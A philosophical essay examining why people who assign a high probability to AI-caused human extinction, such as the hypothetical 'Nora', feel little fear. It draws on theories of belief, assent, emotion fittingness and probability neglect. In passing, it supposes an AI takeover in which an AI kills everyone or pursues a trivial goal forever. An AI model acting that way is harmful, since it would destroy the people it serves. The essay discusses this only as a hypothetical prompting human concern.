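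The more important question is how many cases alief explains. Gendler relies partly on experiments in which words influence people without their noticing. In one, participants who had unscrambled sentences containing words such as "wrinkle" and "bingo" walked to the lift more slowly. When Stéphane Doyen and colleagues (2012) repeated this experiment, participants walked more slowly only if the experimenters expected them to. Gendler's claim that alief governs most everyday behaviour depends partly on such studies, though the Skywalk example doesn't. Albahari (2014) accepts that alief is a real kind of state but argues that it explains less than Gendler thinks. If so, some conflicts between what people say and how they react may be conflicts within belief.

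### In-between belief

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, thinks of belief as a pattern of dispositions. According to *How in between cases of belief differ* (2015), to believe something is to be disposed, other things being equal, to act and react like a stereotypical believer of it. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge says so when asked, goes there when she wants some, and is surprised to find none. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel also includes how a person thinks and what she experiences, so a missing feeling can count against a belief.

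People can partly fit the pattern of a belief. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2010) discusses people who sincerely say one thing but are disposed to act as if they thought another. In one example, Ben reads in an email that a bridge on his way to work is closed, and he realises at once that he will need another route. But he drives towards the bridge the next morning, and again the morning after. He doesn't allow extra time, and he persuades his spouse to collect the dry cleaning although his new route goes right past the shop. Schwitzgebel calls this in-between believing, because it isn't quite right to say either that Ben believes the bridge is closed or that he doesn't.

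Nora would be in between as well. She gives her figure when asked, defends it and reasons from it, as a believer would. But news about AI doesn't unsettle her, and she feels no dread. So she partly believes that there is a 30% chance of extinction, which is different from believing to degree 0.3 that extinction will happen.

This verdict depends on what we expect a typical believer to feel. Nora is missing a central part of the pattern if typical believers are like patients who have just heard that they have a 30% chance of dying within the year, but she may be missing nothing if they are like healthy people who accept that they will die one day. We can't tell from AI researchers' public statements which comparison is right, since Jack Clark is deeply afraid, while Eliezer Yudkowsky is steady despite being more pessimistic than almost anyone.

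The phrase "other things being equal" causes a further difficulty because it allows for cases in which something prevents fear. A person on tranquillisers, for example, can fully believe that she is in danger and not feel afraid. Perhaps being abstract and decades away also keeps a danger from causing fear. If this is true for nearly everyone, then calm is the normal reaction to believing in such a danger, and Nora fits the pattern after all.

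Schwitzgebel's opponents are intellectualists, who hold that people believe whatever they sincerely judge to be true. On their view, Nora believes in the 30% chance whatever she feels. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues instead for an account based on action. Schwitzgebel's own argument, in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, is partly practical. He thinks we should use the word "belief" for what we care about most, which is how people act in and react to the world overall, and that a demanding standard encourages people to examine themselves. This gives Nora a reason to notice how little her estimate affects her, but it isn't evidence that her credence is lower than she says. She could accept everything he says about her reactions and still call herself a believer.

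Gendler denies that the people in her examples are in between believing and not believing. The cases Schwitzgebel first described as in-between, in 2001, included gradual forgetting, not thinking something through, and changing with one's mood. The visitors to the Skywalk have a complete and steady belief with something else alongside it. Nora resembles them if her 30% estimate is equally steady, but she resembles Ben if she forgets it whenever nobody is asking about it.

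*Dissonance and Irrationality* (2014) argues that such people have two contradictory beliefs, a conflict that the in-between account misses. On this view, Nora believes both that the chance is 30% and that everything will be fine. Her calm alone is weak evidence of the second belief, because people can be calm about things they think are dangerous. We would have better evidence if she used that belief as a premise, for example by assuring her nephew that he will certainly live to see 2080.

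Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, defends the rival theory that a belief is a representation stored in the mind, and argues that this theory can also explain in-between cases. On this theory, Ben might have stored the fact that the bridge is closed but not retrieve it when he starts the car. Nora may likewise have the belief in full but rarely retrieve her 30% estimate unless someone asks about AI.

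All of these views treat Nora's 30% credence as fairly stable. Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, suggests that a person's degree of confidence may change with the context. His example is someone who declares that death isn't bad and then trembles when it seems imminent. On this view, Nora's credence could be 30% in a discussion of AI and close to zero at breakfast. She would be answering truthfully in the discussion, but her answer wouldn't describe what she thinks the rest of the time.

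### Notional and real assent

In 1870, the English theologian John Henry Newman described a state like Nora's. In *Notional and Real Assent*, a chapter of his *Grammar of Assent*, he distinguishes two ways of accepting a proposition as true. A person's assent is notional when she thinks of the proposition in abstract terms, and real when she thinks of it as something concrete, usually with the help of images from experience.

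The names "notional" and "real" assent can mislead. The Oxford philosopher H. H. Price explains in his lecture *Newman's Distinction between Real and Notional Assent* that Newman took "real" from the Latin *res*, "thing". People can be sincere when they give notional assent, and they can give real assent to something false, as when a child is convinced that there is a bogeyman in the shoe cupboard. Price's own example is that everybody agrees the United States is large, but people take in how large it is when they spend three and a half days crossing it by train.

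In *Real Assents*, Newman recalls a famous letter in which the Duke of Wellington warned that Britain's defences were weak. Everyone accepted what the Duke said, and not merely on his authority, yet few people felt that it was true, and nothing came of it. Eleven years later, after an attempt on Napoleon III's life, French colonels directed their anger at Britain. The British suddenly found the old facts alarming, and volunteers began to organise. According to Newman, the facts had not changed but had moved from people's intellect to their imagination.

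Nora's assent is notional. Newman thought that assent has no degrees, so he would not conclude that she is less sure than someone who is terrified. When we call one person's assent stronger than another's, he says, we are comparing how vividly they grasp what they assent to. On this view, Nora can be completely sincere about her figure and still feel nothing.

Newman's account is hard to apply to probabilities, though. He calls assent to the claim that something is probable "opinion", and says that opinion is always notional because "probable" is an abstract word. By that rule, Nora's assent to a 30% chance would remain notional even if she became terrified. She could come to imagine extinction itself concretely, but she doesn't assent to the claim that it will happen, since she thinks it probably won't.

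Price, correcting Newman, points out that every proposition contains some abstract concepts, so assent can be more or less real but never wholly so. Nora could therefore think quite concretely about the event she gives a 30% chance, even though "chance" itself stays abstract. Price also mostly sides with John Locke, whose view he discusses in *Degrees of Assent*. Locke held that assent falls from full assurance to doubt and distrust as probability falls from near certainty. The modern idea of a credence is much closer to this view than to Newman's. If we combine Locke's account of confidence with Newman's account of vividness, we can say that Nora has 30% confidence in something she grasps only weakly.

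Newman thought that beliefs come to feel real mainly through mental images. His own were unusually rich, and he could recall the taste of a peach or the scent of a clematis almost as if it were there. Price doubts that everyone needs such images. When Francis Galton asked people to describe their mental picture of their breakfast table, some couldn't understand the request. Price argues that detail matters more than pictures, and that a person can be moved by describing a scene to himself in words. Joe Carlsmith couldn't picture how AI would kill him. If Price is right, Carlsmith might have made the danger feel more real by working out in words, step by step, what would happen to particular people.

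Price also noticed that abstractions move some people deeply, a point Newman had left out. A mathematician may lose sleep over whether one statement follows from another. Similarly, a researcher could spend years on AI risk because the arguments fascinate her, without the danger ever becoming concrete. Long hours of work on the subject would then be poor evidence that the danger feels real.

Newman calls the weakest kind of notional assent "profession", which is little more than assertion. He describes people who repeat an authority's conclusions and have even learned the arguments by heart, as a careless schoolboy learns Euclid. If Nora had picked up her 30% estimate from colleagues and couldn't say what would change it, she would be professing a credence rather than having one. She would look much the same to other people, because those who merely profess something can be fluent and don't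 always realise they are only professing it.

### Factual belief and religious credence

Some critics say that belief in AI doom is a kind of religion. This is usually just an insult, but the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen's work offers a way to make the claim precise. In *Religious Credence Is Not Factual Belief* (2014), he argues that many religious people don't believe their doctrines in the same way they believe that fire burns. He calls their attitude toward these doctrines "religious credence", using "credence" in a sense unrelated to probability.

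According to Van Leeuwen, factual belief operates in every practical setting, guides what a person infers and imagines, and changes in response to contrary evidence. A child who pretends that a stick is a sword still believes it is a stick, and that belief guides the child throughout the game. Religious credence lacks these features. People act on it mainly at particular times and places, it can survive evidence against it, and it helps define who belongs to the group. Van Leeuwen cites Rita Astuti and Paul Harris's study of the Vezo people of Madagascar, in which participants were more likely to say that a dead man still had thoughts and feelings after hearing about his tomb than after hearing about his corpse in a medical setting.

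Price's lecture *Half-Belief* describes a related state that has some characteristics of belief but not others. One of his examples is a man who avoids walking under ladders, even if this means stepping into a muddy street. When he is late for a train, he walks straight under the ladder and feels no qualms. His superstition disappears when following it might make him miss the train, although the evidence for it hasn't changed.

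Applied to AI, the charge would be that people state a high p(doom) at conferences and online, where it shows that they are serious or that they belong, and drop it everywhere else. This extends Van Leeuwen's argument, which is about religion. Nora's calm is not evidence that her belief is religious, because none of the three marks of factual belief is a feeling. People calmly hold plenty of factual beliefs about terrible things, such as the eventual death of the Sun, and religious credences often come with strong emotion.

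The charge would be hard to sustain if Nora's figure affected what she thinks about other subjects. If she gives a 30% chance to extinction by 2060, she can't consistently give more than 70% to a football World Cup taking place in 2062. An interviewer could ask her about the World Cup weeks later, without mentioning AI. If she says 65%, the extinction figure is shaping her other forecasts, as a factual belief would. If she says 95%, she may not hold the extinction figure as a factual belief, or she may have failed to make the connection, so the interviewer should point out the conflict and see which number she changes. Glüer and Wikforss defend an account of belief that includes this kind of theoretical reasoning as well as action.

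The charge would also be weaker if Nora changed her estimate when the evidence changed. Many philosophers think that a state which doesn't respond to evidence isn't a belief, as Helton notes in *The Revisability View of Belief*. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton both changed their minds in response to new systems or arguments, which is a good sign, but they moved towards the people who were already worried. A revision would be more telling if it lowered the person's standing in her own group, for example if a prominent pessimist publicly halved her estimate.

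Failing one of these tests would not be enough to show that Nora's belief isn't an ordinary factual one. The philosopher Neil Levy (2017) replied to Van Leeuwen that factual beliefs can also depend on the setting, so this feature doesn't distinguish them from religious ones. For example, Ben drives towards a bridge that he has read is closed, but nobody would call his attitude to the bridge religious.

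### Knowing without believing

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thinks nearly everyone shares Nora's condition. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), he claims that people do not believe in the catastrophes they know are coming. He was arguing against the precautionary principle, which tells governments how to act when scientists are uncertain. In his view, the obstacle is usually not uncertainty but that people who know enough to act don't find the disaster credible until it has happened.

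Dupuy draws on the philosopher Henri Bergson's memory of the outbreak of the First World War. For years before 1914, war had seemed to Bergson both probable and impossible. When he read in a newspaper that Germany had declared war on France, he felt as though a character from a book had quietly entered the room. He was astonished at how easily the war had passed from abstract to concrete. Afterwards, war seemed an ordinary part of the world, as if it had always been possible.

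"Probable and impossible" describes Nora better than "knowing without believing" does. She doesn't know that extinction is coming, and thinks it more likely that it isn't. At most she knows that the risk is serious, and experts dispute even that. Dupuy's formula fits best when the danger is well established. To apply it to Nora, we have to replace knowledge that an event will happen with a probability that it will. The paradox then becomes much milder, because it isn't contradictory to give something a 30% chance and be unable to take it seriously.

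The formula is also ambiguous. Philosophers usually hold that knowing something requires believing it, so Dupuy would be contradicting himself if he meant belief in the ordinary sense. Everyday usage is looser. When Blake Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2013) gave people several stories, including one about a driver like Ben, they were more likely to say that the character knew something than that he believed it. Dupuy probably means that the catastrophe doesn't seem real, which would be much the same state that Newman describes. But Newman thought that an advocate or a change in circumstances could make an abstract truth feel real in time, as the French colonels did, whereas Dupuy thinks a catastrophe normally becomes credible only once it is too late.

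### Whether 30% is still her credence

Most of these accounts leave Nora's figure standing and locate the problem somewhere else.

| Account | Is 30% Nora's credence? | What she lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Alief | Yes | An automatic response that fits the figure |
| In-between belief | Only partly | Some of the reactions of a typical believer |
| Contradictory beliefs | Yes, but she also believes that all will be well | Consistency |
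| Shifting degrees of belief | Yes when she says it, perhaps not at other times | A stable credence |
| Notional assent, as Price amends it | Yes | A concrete grasp of what may happen |
| Religious credence | No | A figure that answers to evidence and guides her other beliefs |
| Dupuy | Yes, if his claim covers probabilities | A sense that the catastrophe is possible |

An interviewer could ask Nora the World Cup question in several settings, such as at work, at a family dinner and while she is booking a holiday. If her answers stay near 65%, her credence isn't shifting with the context, and she isn't dropping it outside her group. If she says 65% at work and 95% at dinner, the difference supports both Rowbottom's view and the charge of religious credence. To tell those two apart, the interviewer could show her a strong new argument and see whether her figure at work changes in response.

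In a second experiment, the interviewer would give her a detailed account of how an AI takeover might unfold in her own town, then ask how afraid she is and what her estimate is. If she becomes afraid and still says 30%, she already had the credence and lacked only the response, as Gendler and Newman would expect. If her estimate jumps too, the result is harder to interpret, because detail makes events seem likelier. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) found that people gave a higher probability to a flood caused by an earthquake in California than to a flood anywhere in North America, although the second includes the first. The interviewer would therefore have to ask again a week later to see whether the change had lasted.

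Alief and notional assent are difficult to tell apart, because both predict that a vivid story will frighten Nora. But real assent requires her to accept the story, whereas an alief doesn't. Gendler discusses a man who shrieks at a film in which green slime oozes towards the camera, though he knows he is in no danger. Nora could test for this difference by watching a film about killer robots that she thinks absurd and, on another day, reading an equally vivid scenario that she finds plausible. If the two frighten her equally and the fear fades equally fast, alief is enough to explain it. If only the plausible scenario leaves her uneasy the next morning, her acceptance of it is making a difference, which Newman's distinction explains and Gendler's doesn't.

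Schwitzgebel could accept any of these results and still say that Nora is in between. He and the intellectualists disagree about how much a person has to do and feel to count as believing something, not about what Nora will say or feel in an experiment.

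## How much fear a probability calls for

Suppose Nora's credence in extinction really is 30%. A friend might accept this and still object to her calm, because he thinks anyone who sees such a danger ought to be afraid. He could make the same argument about a much lower figure:

1. A 10% chance of human extinction is a grave danger.
2. Fear is fitting towards a grave danger, in proportion to how grave it is.
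3. Someone who fails to feel a fitting emotion is at fault.
4. So someone who gives extinction a 10% chance and stays calm is at fault.

An emotion is fitting if it represents its object correctly. Fear represents its object as dangerous, so it is fitting to fear a wild boar in the path but not a monster under the bed. The friend is therefore accusing Nora of something like a mistake, rather than selfishness or laziness.

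### What extinction would mean to the person

In *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, Blatter (2025) defines danger as a probability, above zero and below one, of harm to something valued. The gravity of a 10% chance of extinction therefore depends partly on what a person stands to lose.

An American woman of 35 has roughly a 2% chance of dying within ten years from ordinary causes. If she also faces an independent 10% chance of extinction in that time, her risk of dying is 1 − 0.98 × 0.9, or about 12%, which is six times as high. For a man of 80 who already has a 60% chance of dying within ten years, the same calculation gives only 64%, so Geoffrey Hinton's remark that he was okay because he was 77 makes sense. But old age justifies being calm about other people's deaths only if the person doesn't care what happens after he dies.

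In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) asks readers to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects most people to feel profound dismay. He thinks few would be indifferent because they won't be there to see it, and few would weigh the end of all joy against the end of all torture before deciding whether to be upset.

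The dismay might be only about loved ones, who would die violently and early. So Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years. Everyone can live to old age, but there will be no one after them. People sink into apathy, and the government opens pornography shops because even sex has lost its appeal. Scheffler assumes only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of much of what they do. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little point in looking for a cure that would take fifty years to find. Scheffler calls this assumption the afterlife conjecture, using "afterlife" to mean that other people go on living after one's own death.

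Everyone now alive will die fairly soon, and no one treats that as an emergency, but the infertile world does seem like a catastrophe. Scheffler draws the surprising conclusion that, in some respects, people care more that strangers will be born than that they themselves will survive. He argues that this isn't merely dread of growing old with no young people to look after them, since the prospect would be just as terrible if robots provided excellent care.

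Scheffler's evidence is a novel and his own sense of how people would react, and he admits this is speculation. Gray (2017) objects in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling* that value and meaning might survive in both scenarios. A commentary published by IEET, a technology think tank, is sympathetic to Scheffler but allows that someone who already finds life pointless might not be bothered. Both scenarios also make extinction certain, and the main reaction in them is a loss of purpose, or what Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* calls demoralization. So we can learn little from them about how afraid to be of a 10% chance. But they do give us a reason to doubt people who say extinction doesn't matter to them because they will be dead, at least until those people have imagined the infertile world.

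Other people are calm because they wouldn't mind AI replacing humanity. In a 2023 talk, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them instead of resisting it. Scheffler says in a footnote that nonhuman successors might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history was connected with ours, but he doubts that their survival would seem as good as our own.

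The view that AI could be a worthy successor to humanity may justify calm about a slow and voluntary handover, but it is a poor reason to be calm about a takeover. An AI that killed everyone might not be a worthy successor, because it might have no experiences or might pursue a trivial goal forever. Even if it were worthy, eight billion people would have died early, including everyone the calm person loves.

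Someone might still be sincerely indifferent to all of this. If danger means a threat to what she values, she faces little danger and her calm is accurate. If it means a threat to what is valuable whether or not she cares about it, her calm is inaccurate, but only because of her indifference. She has not misjudged the risk, so the friend would have to argue with her about the worth of human life.

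### Whether fear requires belief

Nora thinks AI probably won't cause extinction, so she doesn't believe that it will. If an emotion requires outright belief, which means simply taking something to be true, her 30% credence might not call for any fear.

Blame seems to work this way. Buchak argued in *Belief, Credence, and Norms* (2014) that whether to blame someone depends on whether you believe she did wrong, and how much to blame her depends on how bad the act was. Suppose you believe, with 99% credence, that one person stole a candy bar, and you have a 20% credence that another stole from a hungry orphan. If the second theft deserves twenty times as much blame as the first, multiplying blame by credence would give 0.99 for the candy bar and 4 for the orphan. But people feel slightly indignant at the first person and not at all at the second.

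A high credence isn't always enough for blame either. In another of Buchak's cases, your phone disappears from a room where only Jake and Barbara were present, and you know that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. Your credence that Jake took it should be 10/11, or about 91%, but Buchak thinks you shouldn't believe he did or blame him. Suppose instead that men and women are equally likely to steal, but a witness who is right 90% of the time says she saw Jake take it. Your credence is slightly lower, at 90%, yet you can reasonably believe he took it. Buchak concludes that belief depends on the kind of evidence as well as its strength.

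Buchak suggests that fear may resemble blame. It may be appropriate only when a person justifiably believes that something is dangerous. If so, her credence wouldn't settle whether she should be afraid.

People can fear a harm without believing it will happen. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that one in ten people with a scan like hers has a malignant tumour. The patient doesn't believe she has one, but it would be strange to tell her that she therefore has nothing to fear. Similarly, most people would be more afraid of a 20% chance of losing a leg than of a 99% chance of missing a bus.

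The patient's fear also rests on statistics alone, whereas blame needs more than statistics. In *Statistical resentment*, Enoch and Spectre argue that knowing 95% of your co-workers badmouth each other can never make it appropriate to resent a particular one. They think the same is true of a wider set of attitudes, which doesn't seem to include fear of illness.

Another pair of Buchak's examples suggests why. A doctor may choose a drug because people from the patient's ethnic group often have a certain condition, but a police officer should not stop a driver just because people from her group are often impaired, since stopping her implies a judgement about her. Blame also judges someone, so it should wait until the matter is settled. A patient's fear of a tumour doesn't accuse anyone, so this reason for waiting doesn't apply to it.

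However, Buchak's suggestion was about believing that something is dangerous, and the patient does believe that. She believes she has a one-in-ten chance of cancer, which is a danger. Her fear depends on this outright belief about a probability. Nora is in the same position if she believes there is a serious chance of extinction.

Some people who state a p(doom) may not believe that the chance of doom is that number. Buchak distinguishes having a credence of 10% from believing that the chance is 10%, which is a claim about the evidence or the world and can be mistaken. Someone whose figure is "just gut", as Hinton described his, might have no settled view of how dangerous AI is. But that is a weak reason to be calm. If the doctor had said, "I honestly can't tell, but perhaps one in ten," the patient would have just as much reason to be afraid.

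### Badness times probability

In decision theory, a person chooses between actions by multiplying how good or bad each outcome is by its probability and adding up the results. The friend could use the same rule for fear:

fitting fear = badness of the harm × probability of the harm

If fear should be proportional to the expected number of deaths, a 10% chance of human extinction calls for eight billion times as much fear as a patient's 10% chance of dying from a tumour, because the expected deaths are 800 million (0.1 × 8 billion) and 0.1. Nobody could feel that much fear. If the greatest terror a person can feel is instead the right response to the extinction risk, the patient should feel almost no fear of her tumour. At most, people can feel more fear for a greater danger until their fear reaches a limit.

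The rule also fails when harm is certain. A 10% chance of losing $10,000 is something to fear, but a certain loss of $1,000, which has the same product of probability and harm, calls for annoyance or resignation. Blatter thinks a terrible harm that is certain to happen calls for dread or despair rather than fear, though he grants this is controversial. If he is right, fear should increase with probability only up to a point, and then give way to another emotion.

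The friend could argue better by comparing Nora with the patient than by using the formula. Suppose both face a 10% chance of dying within the next ten years, the patient from a tumour and Nora from AI. Each may die with her plans unfinished, but in Nora's case everyone she loves would die too. If fear is fitting for the patient, at least as much should be fitting for Nora. This comparison doesn't require a number for how bad extinction is, and it works even for someone who doesn't care about future generations.

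But it assumes that the two probabilities are equally well founded. Blatter distinguishes a fitting emotion from a warranted one, which is one that the person's evidence supports. If you have good reason to think you have won the lottery but haven't, your joy is warranted but not fitting.

To show that the distinction causes trouble, Blatter imagines an investor whose broker calls to say that the stock market has just crashed. The phone dies before she can say which stocks fell, and the investor panics. But his money is already either lost or safe, so there is no longer any objective chance of losing it. He knows this, so he also knows that his fear can't be fitting if danger requires an objective chance. And if an emotion is warranted only when a person has reason to think it fitting, his fear isn't warranted either, even though it seems reasonable. Blatter's solution is to explain fittingness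 in terms of warrant, rather than warrant in terms of fittingness.

Part of the uncertainty about AI resembles the investor's. How hard it is to control a superintelligent system may already be a fact, though nobody knows it. If control turns out to be easy, there may never have been much objective danger, but people with good evidence for a 10% risk would still have been right to be afraid. So the friend should accuse Nora of lacking a warranted fear, which means he has to consider her evidence. If she has no good grounds for saying 30%, she should change the figure before she changes how she feels.

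### Danger decades away

Nora's figure covers the years up to 2060, while the patient's tumour might kill her much sooner. Perhaps a distant danger calls for concern rather than fear, where concern is a steady disposition to pay attention and act. Fear prepares the body to run or freeze, and Nora can't run from something that may happen in 2055.

Other distant dangers suggest that fear can still be fitting. A 20-year-old whose mother has Huntington's disease has a 50% chance of having inherited it, and symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50. Few people would call her fear a mistake. But it wouldn't be a mistake either if she felt afraid only from time to time and merely concerned in between. The friend can expect the same of Nora, which is much less than he seemed to be asking for.

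A catastrophe can be so distant that even a little fear of it is too much. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The joke works because that day is billions of years away. Scheffler takes it as a fact that most people can accept the eventual end of humanity. He thinks they need humanity to last only for a long and indefinite time after their own deaths, and suspects that they can't fit billions of years into their thinking about what matters.

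None of this gives Nora a reason to be calm, since she may well be alive in 2060. It applies even less to warnings about a single decade. She might reply that there is still time for someone to prevent the catastrophe, but her 30% estimate should already account for that, so she can't count it again.

### When a fitting emotion is required

Many people defend their calm by saying that fear would do no good. In 2000, the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argued that such replies confuse two questions. An emotion is fitting if it represents its object accurately, but whether it is good to have depends on its effects or its morality. Envy may be fitting if a rival has something good that you lack, even if it is wrong to envy her. It is a mistake, which they call the moralistic fallacy, to conclude that an emotion doesn't fit because it would be wrong to feel it. Similarly, extinction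 could be frightening even if fear would ruin Nora's sleep, and a campaigner can't show that it is frightening by pointing out that scared voters demand regulation.

The same distinction creates a problem for the friend, because if "fitting" means only "accurate", Nora may not have to feel what is fitting. *Toward a strong normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* (2025) points out that people use "ought" for very different claims about emotions. A parent who tells a child not to fear monsters under the bed means that there aren't any. Someone who says it is okay to be upset by bad news is allowing an emotion without demanding it.

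Most fitting emotions seem to be optional. A good joke is still funny the tenth time, but nobody is at fault for not laughing. Around 170,000 people die every day, and each death is sad for someone, but a person who tried to mourn them all would have no time for anything else.

Some philosophers have nevertheless thought that people can be at fault for not being afraid. Aristotle wrote that a man who feared nothing, not even earthquakes or the waves, would be mad or insensible. That doesn't describe Nora, who may fear plenty of other things. Hans Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), argued that people have a duty to imagine the long-term effects of technology and to summon a feeling appropriate to them. This is closer to her case, but the duty is moral, so neglecting it would make her irresponsible rather than mistaken.

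The friend can make a better argument from Scheffler's account of valuing. According to Scheffler, someone who values something normally believes it is valuable, is liable to feel emotions about it and to see those emotions as deserved, and treats its needs as reasons to act. So if Nora values the people around her, she should be liable to fear for them when she thinks they are in danger.

A person can be liable to feel fear without always feeling it. Suppose a father has just heard that his daughter has a 10% chance of dying in surgery. Nobody would find it strange if he were calm while filling in the hospital's forms. But if he stayed calm all night with nothing to distract him, and wasn't relieved when she survived, people would wonder whether he understood the surgeon or cared about his daughter. He might be in shock, which would excuse him. Nora is likewise not at fault for a calm day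 at work. Her calm needs an explanation only if it continues when she is thinking about the danger and what it would mean for people she loves.

### Unwanted fear and missing fear

Philosophers have written much more about fear that shouldn't be there than about fear that is missing. A recalcitrant emotion persists even though it conflicts with the person's considered judgement. A standard example, used in *Navigating recalcitrant emotions* (Grzankowski, 2020), is someone who knows that roller coasters aren't dangerous but fears them anyway.

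People sometimes fear things they believe are safe. This is awkward for judgement theories, on which an emotion is at least partly a judgement or belief. If fear of a roller coaster includes the belief that it is dangerous, then a frightened rider who believes it is safe has contradictory beliefs. That description seems too harsh, because she isn't as confused as someone who asserts a contradiction.

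Perceptual theories compare emotions to perceptions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after you have measured them. On this view, the ride similarly feels dangerous to the rider even though she knows it is safe, and she isn't contradicting herself. But the comparison seems to excuse her fear too readily, because there does seem to be something irrational about being terrified of a ride you know is safe, and seeing an illusion isn't irrational. Grzankowski notes that recalcitrant emotions have been a problem for perceptual theories too.

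People who think AI is dangerous but don't fear it are an even harder case for the simplest judgement theory. If fear were just the judgement that something is dangerous, Nora couldn't make that judgement without being afraid. To keep the theory as it is, a defender would have to say that she doesn't really think AI is dangerous, or that she is afraid without knowing it. Neither answer fits Joe Carlsmith well, since he worked on the risk for years and was puzzled that he didn't feel afraid. The defender could instead say that fear also requires something else, such as a bodily feeling, which would allow Nora to judge AI dangerous without being afraid.

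On a perceptual theory, the danger looks smaller to Nora than it is. The Sun looks no bigger than a coin, even to people who know it is far larger than the Earth. They aren't being irrational, because that is how a huge object looks from far away. Nora's sense of danger may similarly be too weak to register a threat that is years away and has no visible form, which would be a limitation but not a failure of reasoning.

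Missing fear therefore seems less of a fault than unwanted fear on either theory. The rider's fear represents the ride as dangerous, which she knows is false. If Nora feels nothing about AI, she has no feeling that could misrepresent it. She is more like someone who has accepted an argument's premises but not yet drawn the conclusion than someone who contradicts herself. People don't have to draw every conclusion they could, though they can be at fault for missing an important one when they are thinking about the question.

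But it matters whether Nora feels nothing or feels safe. A feeling of safety, like the "all fine" alief she may have on an ordinary morning, represents the world as free of serious danger. If she feels safe while thinking about AI, that feeling conflicts with her judgement, as the rider's fear does, so it is a recalcitrant emotion.

The friend can therefore keep a weaker version of his conclusion. If someone has good evidence for a 10% chance of extinction within her lifetime, cares about the people who would die, and never feels afraid even when she thinks about it carefully, then her feelings don't reflect something she knows and cares about. That is a shortcoming, but a much smaller one than contradicting herself. The weaker conclusion also applies to far fewer people than the original, which covered anyone who gave a high probability and slept well.

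### Terror at a tiny probability

People can also make the opposite error and fear a danger far more than it warrants. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for the tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and give too little weight to how likely it is. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) gives the example of people who would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 risk of losing $900. The expected loss is only 90 cents, but they might just be very cautious. If they would also pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of the same loss, where the expected loss is less than a cent, they are giving too little weight to the probability.

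Probability neglect can cause calm as well as terror. Sunstein points out that people may treat a risk as if it didn't exist, even when the lifetime chance of harm is far from trivial. A nervous flyer and a smoker who never thinks about cancer may both be ignoring the odds.

Someone who is terrified of extinction at a probability of 1% isn't clearly contradicting her own judgement that it is unlikely. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), Sunstein argues that terrorists can create public fear that greatly exceeds the "discounted harm", which is the harm multiplied by its probability. Fear of extinction can't easily exceed the discounted harm by so much, because at 1% that harm is 80 million deaths. Each person's own risk is also at least 10,000 times that of dying on a typical airline flight, which is below one in a million, so her terror is easier to justify than a nervous flyer's.

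Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) warn in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that fearsome risks often lead to harmful overreactions. One of their reasons is that most terrible events are very unlikely. This is a good reason to be suspicious of strong fear in general, but experts disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is that unlikely.

Terror is much harder to defend at a probability of one in a billion. The expected harm is then eight deaths among everyone alive, and each person's own risk is negligible. But if a person applies the multiplication rule and also counts ten quadrillion people who might live in the future, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing them all comes to ten million lives. By that reasoning, almost any story about the end of the world, however far-fetched, would call for terror. This is another reason not to use the rule as a guide to fear, even if it is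 a good guide to action.

Probability neglect is therefore hard to detect from how afraid someone is. A better test is whether their fear would change if the probability did. Suppose a woman is terrified at 1%, then sees convincing evidence that the true figure is one in a billion. If she is just as terrified a month later, she is neglecting probability, even if her original fear was fitting. Nora can test her calm the same way, by asking whether she would feel any different at 3% or at 90%. If she wouldn't, her calm has little to do with her estimate.

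Sunstein makes an exception for cases in which people can't assign a probability at all, when he thinks they might do well to focus on the worst case. This is a problem for critics who say both that p(doom) figures are meaningless and that frightened people are ignoring the odds, because if there are no odds, frightened people can't be ignoring them.

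## Whether a lack of fear is evidence against the risk

Nora's friend says her feelings should match her estimate of 30%, but she could reply that perhaps the estimate should change to fit her feelings. She reached it by following arguments about machines that nobody has built, while her calm comes from decades of living in a world that has always carried on. If the two conflict, perhaps she should doubt the arguments.

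### When calm counts as evidence

Nora's calm is evidence against the danger only if she is more likely to feel calm in a world where AI turns out safe than in one where it doesn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a credence in response to evidence, gives the size of the effect:

odds of doom given the calm = earlier odds × P(calm if doom is coming) / P(calm if it isn't)

Suppose Nora's credence in an AI catastrophe is 30%, which means odds of 3 to 7. She usually senses danger, so she has a 90% chance of feeling calm if AI is safe, but only a 30% chance if a catastrophe is on its way. Her calm should then lower the odds to 1 to 7, a credence of 12.5%. But if she has an 80% chance of feeling calm even with a catastrophe on its way, her credence should fall only to about 28%.

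People sometimes sense a danger before they can explain it. The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed a fire commander who had ordered his crew out of a burning house because something felt wrong, moments before the floor collapsed. The commander had thought the fire was in the kitchen, but it was in the basement. The living room was hotter and quieter than a kitchen fire would have made it, and he had reacted to this without knowing what it meant.

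Klein and Daniel Kahneman (2009) concluded that intuitions like his deserve trust if the environment contains reliable clues and the person has had plenty of practice with feedback. Firefighters see many fires and soon learn whether they were right, but nobody has practiced telling a safe superintelligence from a dangerous one.

An engineer who has watched machine learning systems fail for ten years may have a good sense of their weaknesses. Yoshua Bengio's calm in 2019 came partly from knowing how little the systems in his laboratory could do. Calm based on such experience is good evidence about the systems a person has worked with, but much weaker evidence about systems that don't exist yet.

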